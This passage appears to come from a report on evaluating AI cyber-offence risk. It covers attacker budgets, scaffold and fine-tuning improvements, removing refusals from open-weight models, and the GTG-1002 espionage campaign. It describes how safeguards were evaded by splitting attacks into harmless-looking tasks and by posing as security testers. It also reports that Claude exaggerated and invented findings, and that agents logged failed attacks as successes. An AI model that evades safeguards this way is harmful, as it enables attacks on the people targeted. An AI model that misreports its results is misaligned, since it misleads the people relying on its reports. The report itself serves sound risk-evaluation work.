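A low average doesn't always grow like this, however. If an agent solves the same 5% of puzzles every time and never solves the rest, it will still be at 5% after 50 attempts. Most sets of puzzles are somewhere in between. The unmodified Princeton agent solved about 58% of the InterCode test puzzles in one attempt. If they had all been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them within ten attempts, but it reached only 81%, leaving an average of seven of the 36 unsolved.

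### What each change achieved

Wei and colleagues counted the puzzles the agent failed, so all five changes can be compared on the InterCode test set. The numbers are averages over repeated runs.

| Change | Puzzles solved out of 36 |
|---|---|
| More attempts | 20.9 with one attempt, 29.0 with ten |
| More rounds | 17.3 with 10 rounds, 19.8 with 20, 20.9 with 30 |
| Prompt refinement | 19.8 on the first attempt, 29.3 after ten |
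| Self-training | 19.8 before, 19.2 after five passes through the training data, 19.4 after ten |
| Workflow refinement | 19.8 before, 22.8 after two revisions, 22.6 after nine |

The paper's main finding is that eight GPU-hours can improve performance on InterCode by more than 40%. This gain is relative, so a 40% increase raises the 58% baseline to about 81%, a difference of 23 percentage points.

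Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt refinement is the most dangerous of the five changes. It did solve the most puzzles, but its lead over simply trying again stayed below one puzzle out of 36 throughout the ten attempts. The unmodified agent averaged 19.8 puzzles in one group of runs and 20.9 in another, so a lead of that size could easily be noise. Refinement also uses more compute per attempt. Eight GPU-hours allow up to 33 plain attempts at 20 rounds each, but only 15 with refined prompts. The evidence that refinement and retrying both beat the other three changes on this set is much clearer.

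The evidence on self-training is contradictory. Wei and colleagues report that five passes through just 33 successful attempts made the model better on the test puzzles, regardless of how many attempts it was allowed at each. But their failure counts show it doing slightly worse. The counts do support their warning that self-training makes an agent's behavior less varied. After ten passes, the agent was twice as likely to fail by repeating one command until it ran out of rounds. This matters most to an attacker who plans many attempts, because retrying helps little if the agent does the same thing each time.

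Workflow refinement gained about three puzzles, mainly by fixing formatting errors. The original agent lost 2.9 puzzles on average because it wrote commands in a format that the scaffold couldn't parse, and the revised workflows reduced this to zero. A newer model that makes fewer formatting mistakes would have less to gain. Two revisions and a final test used about 5.5 GPU-hours, while nine revisions would have used about 20 and did no better.

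On the harder sets, a single attempt with 20 rounds solved only about 6.5 of the 200 NYU puzzles and 2.6 of the 40 in Cybench, and ten more rounds made almost no difference to either. So the 40% figure describes how much a small amount of compute helped a weak model with problems meant for teenagers. Adding it to another model's score on a different test would be a mistake.

### Targets that remember failed attempts

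Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if earlier actions change how it responds later, and non-stateful if the attacker can always return to the starting point. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords is stateful. An encrypted file that the attacker has copied is non-stateful, because it stays the same no matter how many times the attacker tries to open it.

The Princeton researchers allowed only one attempt (k = 1) against a stateful target. This rules out the two most effective changes in this experiment, repeated attempts and prompt refinement, because the model needs a failed attempt to learn from when refining its prompt. More rounds can still help, though on InterCode the benefit stopped at 40 rounds, which took about 2.5 GPU-hours. Otherwise the attacker has to prepare in advance by studying the target, building a copy and practicing on it.

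The number of attempts can make a very large difference for a strong agent too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the pass@k formula, an attacker who could reset the network and try three times would have about a 71% chance of success, compared with 30% for a single try. The same person with the same agent could be in either situation, so an evaluator who knows only who controls the scaffold can't tell which number applies.

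Even 30% might be too high for a real company. Cooling Tower had no defenders, and the agent started with access to the network. In the Princeton experiment, Wei and colleagues represented a stateful target by counting only one attempt at an ordinary puzzle, and nothing locked the agent out or raised an alarm if it made a mistake partway through either. More rounds would probably help less against a network where each extra command could get the agent caught. AISI says it is adding active defenses to its tests, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulated networks in which AI agents monitor and respond to intruders during the attack.

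A limit of one try per target is also too strict in some cases, because lockouts expire and an attacker can come back from another address. More importantly, many criminals don't care which company they rob. In the Cairn campaign, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, and even if every site kept a record of a failed attack, the next site didn't have it. Such an attacker can use the early victims for practice and revise the scaffold between attempts. To represent this, an evaluator could allow one attempt at each of many networks and let the agent's prompts and workflow change from one to the next.

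(McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently, for tasks in which files and programs persist during an attempt. Their finding that parallel attempts helped least on such tasks isn't evidence about targets that lock attackers out.)

### Repeating the experiment with newer models

The scores in the Princeton experiment are now badly out of date. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested more recent models on 39 of the Cybench puzzles, with a spending limit per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76% with a limit of $0.80 and 86% with $2.10, while the Princeton agent had solved about 6% per attempt. The scaffolds and rules were different, but no plausible difference in scaffolds would explain a gap that large. One pass through all 39 puzzles cost about $16, so the original $36 would now pay for two.

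Nothing Wei and colleagues did to their agent had an effect that large, which suggests that the easiest way to improve an open-weight agent is to wait for a better model. That wait is getting shorter, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which reports AISI's finding that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten.

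A better model could make the five changes matter less, because it fails less often, or matter more, because it learns better from its failures. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The researchers started with a simple agent and four newer open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. After each failure, the model diagnosed what went wrong and rewrote parts of its own scaffold, including its strategy, its rules for using the command line and its library of techniques. The system produced several versions at a time, kept the most promising ones and tried again, with at most 16 attempts per target.

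Trying again without changes soon made little difference. Going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Rewriting the scaffold raised the success rate 13.6 points above that of the 16 unchanged attempts and used 17.5% fewer tokens. Kimi K2.5 solved 30% of the NYU puzzles in one attempt, 40% in 16, and 55% when it could revise its scaffold.

This is a much larger advantage over plain repetition than Wei and colleagues found. Newer models may be better at working out why they failed, but Fan and colleagues also used a more elaborate method and harder targets, so it's hard to tell how much the models contributed. Running both methods on an old model and a new one would help separate these effects. An evaluator who repeats an unchanged agent until its score levels off shouldn't assume that an attacker's score would level off at the same point.

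CyberEvolver learns from failed attacks on a target and then tries again, so it needs a target where one failed attempt doesn't affect the next. Fan and colleagues also tried a method that collects written lessons in a playbook. Kimi K2.5 solved 34% of the NYU puzzles with one playbook for all targets and 43% with a separate playbook for each target. The second version had 16 attempts instead of 4, which may account for some of the difference. But if lessons from one target are less useful on another, an attacker who has to practice on a copy and then gets a single try would gain less from that practice.

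How well self-training works depends on the data. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on 486 successful attempts, compared with 33 at Princeton, which raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. But those attempts came from two other models, so an attacker who copied this approach would be using the kind of outside help that Wei and colleagues ruled out. Extra training can also lower a model's score. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports results for two models that other groups had trained from the same starting model. The starting model scored 19.7% on the NYU puzzles, while the trained models scored 23.4% and 4.8%. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model once and sees its score fall has therefore learned very little about what a more careful attacker could do.

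Both kinds of training rely on the attacker knowing which attempts succeeded. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that a captured flag confirms the result but not how the agent got it. An agent that remembered a published solution would pass the check, but fine-tuning on its attempt would teach it nothing about hacking. Success can be even harder to confirm outside puzzles. BOSSAI's agents recorded failed attacks as successes, and a model trained on those records might learn to do the same.

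Researchers who repeat the experiment will need harder tasks, since an agent that already solves 94% of Cybench, as GPT-5.5 did, has almost no room to improve. Harder tasks still exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. This is a pass@k result, which can't be meaningfully compared with others without knowing k.

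### Using a budget to describe an attacker

Wei and colleagues fixed the attacker's computing budget and looked for the best way to spend it. A fixed budget is an attractive way to specify a threat actor because two laboratories can both test with $36 of compute, even if they might disagree about what a "moderately resourced" attacker can do. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the agents an attacker could build from a model as a bubble around it, and calls compute an imperfect but convenient measure of the bubble's size. If evaluators publish a curve of scores against cost, readers can look up the score for the attacker they are worried about. The Cairn hacker, who spent roughly $5,000, would be about 140 times further along the cost axis than the Princeton attacker.

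The estimate of the attacker's budget doesn't have to be very precise. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, an evaluator who guessed half the attacker's true budget would underestimate the success rate by about 5 points. Confusing a hobbyist with a criminal group that spends a hundred times as much could produce an error of more than 35 points.

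The point where performance stops improving is harder to find. McFadyen and colleagues reported that all ten models they examined on cyber puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, the average attempt in AISI's study cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so many ordinary criminals could afford to go further. AISI thinks performance on its simulated networks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

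How much an attacker spends may depend on their motive. AISI and its partner Irregular recommend calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As attempts are allowed to run longer, this cost tends to fall at first because more of them succeed, then rise because the agent keeps spending on hopeless ones. A criminal who can choose among thousands of victims would do best to stop near the lowest point. A state program that wants one particular network might keep paying long after that, so its test should have a higher spending limit even if both could afford the same amount.

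A budget doesn't fully describe an attacker, though. Kassianik and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the same $2.10 limit as DeepSeek, and it solved nothing because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, and DeepSeek refused none. The test exaggerates the protection because each attempt ended at the first refusal, whereas a real attacker would probably reword the request. Still, what $36 can buy depends on whose model the attacker is using and whether its safeguards are on.

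A compute budget also doesn't measure skill. Wei and colleagues argue that their methods could help less sophisticated attackers because none of the methods requires expert knowledge of hacking. But someone still had to write the refinement prompts, set up the training and choose sensible settings. The self-training budget, for example, covers one successful run of about 7 GPU-hours. An attacker who started with ten passes through the data instead of five would probably have used more than eight GPU-hours on the training alone. Wei and colleagues have since published their code, which reduces the skill an attacker needs, much as Cairn did for people who can't build a scaffold.

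Wei notes that California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute. The Princeton results suggest that a rule should not count training compute alone, because the attacker gained more from extra attempts and better prompts than from changing the weights. The result could be different for a well-funded laboratory with better data and more experienced engineers. OpenAI tried to imitate that kind of attacker before it released gpt-oss.

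## OpenAI's fine-tuning tests before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloaded them could train the refusals away, so OpenAI tried this itself before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

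Developers of other open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which can be very misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that releases weights permanently gives up account monitoring, bans and the option of withdrawing the model. Attackers can also keep upgrading the scaffold, so a test before release has to allow for later improvements. In the notation used for the maximal test, the attacker's set of configurations, A, keeps growing after release, while the test team's set, M, is fixed once testing ends.

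### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has, for example, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Even $1 million is nearly 28,000 times what the Princeton experiment cost. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can give a finished one a lot of extra training.

OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. It first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The rest of the work aimed to make the model more skilled.

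In biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while answering questions from public, internal and synthetic datasets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of this material probably took more expertise than a novice has. They tested the trained model on four sets of questions about planning attacks, practical laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in experiments. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests.

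In cybersecurity, the model had a browser and a command line with security-testing software. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions. OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, to test whether the model could carry out a longer attack.

For comparison, OpenAI tested its closed model o3. In biology it used a helpful-only version, along with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In cybersecurity it used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

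### What the extra training achieved

The training helped considerably in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had a browser. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

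Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve the results. Browsing didn't help much either. The agent didn't try it in 74% of cases, and found useful information only 4% of the time.

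Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI also tried training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues then estimated how far simple repetition could take an attacker. Their formula allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way:

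pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = k^α.

Here p is the estimated success rate of one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated from their fitted curve that the agent would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

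Cost has since become a much smaller obstacle. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so 367 runs would cost about $440. Detection is still an obstacle on live networks.

### Why the comparison doesn't stay valid

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High threshold in both fields. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, it was probably below the threshold too. OpenAI also compared it with other open-weight models to judge how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

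Let g(t) be the best score an attacker could get with gpt-oss t years after its release, and b(t) the best score the same attacker could get without it. The release then adds

max(0, g(t) − b(t)).

OpenAI estimated this difference at t = 0 and found it small. g rises as people discover better training methods and scaffolds, and b rises as developers release better models. If b rises faster, the contribution of gpt-oss shrinks and can reach zero, even if no one makes gpt-oss safer.

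However, b includes models whose developers may have relied on the same argument. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, the best model available to attackers improves by 30 points, even though each developer added only 3. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

The value of b also depends on the attacker. OpenAI used the helpful-only o3 to represent what someone might obtain from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful requests. That is a sensible upper bound for an expert, but a beginner who kept getting blocked would obtain less from o3, so gpt-oss could add more for the beginner than for the expert. The comparison was also biased toward overstating the contribution of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which might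 have done better with the same training.

Astra, OpenAI's best current model, is above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, the Astra models devised new attack techniques and built or repaired their own tools on AISI's hardest network after receiving only the objective. An open-weight model could be far less capable than Astra and still be too dangerous to release, so OpenAI couldn't show that a model was safe to release by showing that it was weaker than Astra.

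### Was OpenAI's attacker too strong or too weak?

The attacker in OpenAI's tests was much stronger than a typical fine-tuner, but in some ways weaker than all the people who might work on the model after its release, taken together.

| Setting | OpenAI's test | A typical fine-tuner | A community over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | gpt-oss with refusals removed and extra training in each field | A copy with refusals removed, perhaps by someone else | Many altered versions, some with new knowledge added |
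| Scaffold | A basic loop | A free one | The best that anyone has published |
| Tools and permissions | A browser and standard security software | Whatever the scaffold supports | Specialist tools and other AI models |
| Compute and attempts | Enough to represent a seven-figure budget | Often a small budget | Many separate budgets |
| Human help | OpenAI's researchers and specialist data | One person or a small group | Researchers, companies and hobbyists, most with no harmful aim |
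| Target environment | Question sets, puzzles and small networks | Ordinary companies | Anything from copied software to defended networks |

The fine-tuned model scored low enough that overestimating the typical fine-tuner did not affect the conclusion. A high score would not have shown whether a hobbyist could match it with a few hundred dollars or whether only a laboratory with expert staff could.

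The more serious concern is that the tests may underestimate what the community could do. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple scaffolds and did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Joshua Clymer's argument that a developer probably can't stand in for the entire research community applies here.

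Outside experiments suggest that some of these omissions matter. Rewriting the scaffold in CyberEvolver and fine-tuning on successful attempts in CTF-Dojo each raised some scores by more than 10 points, though such fine-tuning had barely helped gpt-oss. These gains can't simply be added to OpenAI's results because the models and puzzles differed, but the gains make it hard to treat four points as the most that scaffolding or extra data could achieve.

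Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, provides an even larger example. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version of K3.1 Pro without special limits on hacking data solved 90.5%.

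K3 was already an open-weight model, so another group with enough money and data could in principle have trained it further. Moonshot may have spent far more than OpenAI's assumed attacker, and few groups have its experience. Still, Moonshot's results show that OpenAI's small gains in cybersecurity did not reflect a general limit on further training. The gains may have been small because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, or because 264 puzzles were too narrow a set.

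People could make a released model better at hacking without intending to. gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up, so training it to be a more reliable programmer might also make it a better hacker. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 kept track of an attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both skills are also useful in ordinary software work.

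Fine-tuners may also use models that did not exist when the weights came out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Whether or not that is true, training on a stronger model's answers is a well-known technique, and stronger models keep coming out.

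The size of a developer's safety margin therefore depends on a forecast of how much methods will improve. Suppose a fine-tuned model succeeds 20% of the time at release and better methods double its odds of success each year. Its success rate would reach 50% after two years and 67% after three. A developer that considers 50% dangerous would have to forecast that rise before releasing the weights.

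### Independent tests of newer models

Government institutes have tested newer open-weight models but have not tried to make them as dangerous as possible. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's hacking ability was similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

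UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

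The network was weakly defended and nobody was trying to stop the agent. Still, b had risen a great deal since August 2025, when every model in OpenAI's tests failed even the easy networks without hints. But K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a simple scaffold called a ReAct agent. It set a limit of 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and 1 million weighted tokens for its capture-the-flag tasks, counting the model's output more heavily than its input. Fixed settings make it easier to compare models, but a skilled attacker could choose a better scaffold and continue past these limits.

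CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 altered to stop refusing, and it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI similarly made no special effort to improve the open-weight models in its study and thinks this led it to underestimate them slightly. The underestimate may be slight for someone who downloads a model and runs it with a good general-purpose scaffold. That seems a less safe assumption for a well-funded group that can change the weights, given how much K3 improved with further training.

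These evaluations and OpenAI's therefore simulate different users. A developer preparing an open release could use CAISI's configuration to estimate what the model will let users do on the first day, then fine-tune it with increasingly large budgets. If the hacking score rose from 20% to 25% with $1,000 of training and to 60% with $1 million, the release would mainly help well-funded attackers. If $1,000 were enough to reach 60%, it would help many more attackers.

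### Attackers who don't need to fine-tune

Many attackers don't need to fine-tune the model because it already answers their requests. In September 2026 the AI data company Scale AI gave six models 1,849 prompts written to elicit help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and used 20 tactics for getting around refusals. Another model judged whether each answer both supported an attack and was specific enough to act on.

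*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced such an answer to 44% of the prompts, or roughly 814. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%. An attacker refused by one of the best closed models could often get an answer from the unmodified open-weight model.

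The results don't show how many attacks would succeed. Each prompt got a single response, but an agent has to act on many results in succession. A model can also give specific advice that doesn't work. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having security experts judge what they build.

A model can refuse much more often in conversation than when it works as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits as an agent, which had no openly malicious purpose. A user with some knowledge could get a lot of help by asking for the technical work without giving the reason.

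Refusing direct requests offers little protection if the attacker controls the software around the model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass that required no retraining. Testers measuring an open-weight model's capabilities should therefore remove or bypass its refusals first, then use their fine-tuning budget to make the model more skilled.

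### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit its new Kimi model's underlying hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. A clever prompt can't restore a missing skill the way it can bypass a refusal.

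The version that Moonshot released solved 81% of its exploit tasks, instead of 90.5%. That doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. General programming ability probably accounts for much of the improvement it kept. K3.1 Pro also started as K3, so removing data from the later training couldn't erase anything K3 had already learned.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology-related datasets it used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Removing a whole category of material is a stronger step than halving some datasets and may still work, but a developer has to measure the effect, as Moonshot did.

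Nobody seems to have publicly tested yet how cheaply fine-tuning could restore the 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost. OpenAI was trying to add hacking skill to a model from which nobody had deliberately removed it, so its results can't settle the question. Restoring a skill might be easier if K3.1 Pro already has most of the underlying programming knowledge, but it might be expensive if the missing training involved thousands of carefully built exercises.

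The model's size would keep some hobbyists from fine-tuning it. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just holding the weights would take almost 40 of the H100 chips that the Princeton researchers used, and training needs more memory. Renting a ready-made fine-tuning service would remove much of this obstacle. An evaluator could use such a service to train K3.1 Pro on public hacking exercises with several budgets, and record when its score on new tasks reached 90.5%.

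Attackers might not bother to restore K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, because the rival open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already solves 85.7% of the same tasks, by Moonshot's count. A fully restored K3.1 Pro would score less than 5 points higher than DeepSeek, which anyone can download today. The data removal put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek instead of above it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open releases. If DeepSeek or another developer releases a stronger model next year, Moonshot could leave more hacking material in its next model's training data and still meet that standard.

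## A state program on a commercial model: the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In 2025, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code, a commercial product, and mostly free tools to attack roughly 30 organizations, even though a state program can steal model weights, hire specialists and keep its methods secret.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group's targets included major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and mapped it over the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. If that means four or five, the group got into about 15% of its targets.

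### How the group divided the work

The group built its own scaffold around Claude Code, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software, to let Claude run commands on remote machines, control a browser and analyze code. The scaffold broke each attack into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude, tracked their progress and combined the results. It kept separate records for each target, so Claude could resume work days later without a person explaining what had already happened.

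Dividing the work among copies of Claude helped the group get past the safeguards. Each copy saw only its own task, such as checking whether a password worked, and each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. A developer that measures refusals one request at a time would probably miss an attack like this. Anthropic eventually noticed it because the activity went on for so long. To measure how well a developer detects and stops such campaigns, an evaluator could have experts run one against dummy companies, with the work divided in the same way and every safeguard on, and count how many companies they break into before the developer closes their last account.

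People chose the targets and approved the important steps. They decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of the database ranges, a four-hour job needs about 12 minutes of human attention, so one person who did nothing else could supervise about 20 such jobs at once.

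The operators did only a small part of the work, but it required some expertise. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results carefully. An agent working alone could waste hours on a false password that an expert might reject in a minute. A test without human help could therefore underestimate what this group could do.

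### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The company named no victims and published no technical details, such as network addresses, that other investigators could use to check its account. Some outside security researchers criticized these omissions. Anthropic also published no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. If the group were a criminal gang, the case would provide very little evidence about how states use AI.

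The 80 to 90% estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. That is too fast for a person but not for an ordinary scanning program, so the speed is better evidence of automation than of decisions by Claude.

Anthropic could also see only the work that went through Claude. Suppose it saw 85 hours of work by Claude and 15 by people, and people spent another 50 hours building the scaffold and studying targets elsewhere. Claude would then have done 57% of the total work. The estimate may be fair for the work Anthropic saw, but it doesn't show that a state could replace 80 to 90% of its hackers.

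Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. But Anthropic also admitted that Claude Code helped break into government agencies and made up some of its results, which makes the company's account more believable.

### What the campaign changes for test design

As far as Anthropic could tell, GTG-1002 used Claude with its safeguards on and had no stolen weights or secret hacking tools. It relied on network scanners, password crackers and other standard programs, and most of its custom code connected them to Claude. A test representing it would use much the same configuration as one representing a skilled misuser with more staff. An evaluator who knew only that a state controlled the scaffold might reasonably have assumed stolen weights and secret tools, and turned the safeguards off.

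A state could have good reasons to use a commercial model and common tools. The model may be better than any the state can run itself, and the state doesn't need its own hardware to use it. If the developer catches the group, the group loses some accounts. A group that attacks through a secret flaw may lose the use of that flaw everywhere if a victim catches it, so trying common tools first makes sense even for a group that has better ones.

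The case is weaker evidence about what states don't do, because Anthropic can't observe a state that runs stolen or open weights on its own machines. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, and those teams may have had better tools. The campaign is a good reason to add a commercial model with safeguards to the tests for states, but evaluators should keep testing the case where a state has stolen the weights.

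### What Google saw a year later

Google's third-quarter *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, reports more groups using commercial models in this way. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes the report's findings on two China-linked espionage groups. One used Google's Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, decide what to do next and act. Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved while the group was still trying to build the framework. The other group could send requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex through a single program, and combined the models with standard and open-source hacking tools.

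When a group switches between different developers' models, each developer sees only part of the evidence. A red team that uses only one developer's model exposes its whole campaign to that developer, so the test may make detection look easier than it would be against a group that switches models.

Google also wrote that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, which seems to conflict with other reports from the same year. In May, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, Google itself had described autonomous frameworks that studied targets and checked them for flaws, and had linked some of this activity to suspected Chinese operations against organizations in Asia. In July, suspected China-linked hackers had used a group of agents against Taiwanese government systems.

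Much of the conflict probably comes from the word "fully". The frameworks Google described in May handled the early stages of an attack, and GTG-1002 needed people to approve the later ones. The hackers in Taiwan ran several agents at once, but that doesn't show the agents worked without direction. Google also described only what it had seen, which may not have included the Taiwanese case.

One of Google's cases comes close to full autonomy. A suspected criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems without manual help. Google may have excluded this case because a person planned the operation, or because it involved only one kind of theft.

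Google's assessment changed soon afterward. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published on November 16, describes a shift by attackers to autonomous attacks. By then the Cairn campaign, whose agents worked for hours from short instructions, had been under way for weeks. An evaluator who stands in for a state today should run some tests with people approving the important steps, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign, and others with no human help.

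### Which attacker Zero Energy represents

Zero Energy, the cyber range that both Astra models beat, is probably the closest public test to a state attack on a protected target. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The agent had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research section.

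AISI spent five months building the network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. AISI hadn't planted a route, so the agents had to find their own.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is at least that high. But all 12 runs used the same network with the same setup error, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on 12 different networks.

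The campaign and the test differ in most of the six settings.

| Setting | GTG-1002 in 2025 | Zero Energy in 2026 | Who could have the Zero Energy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
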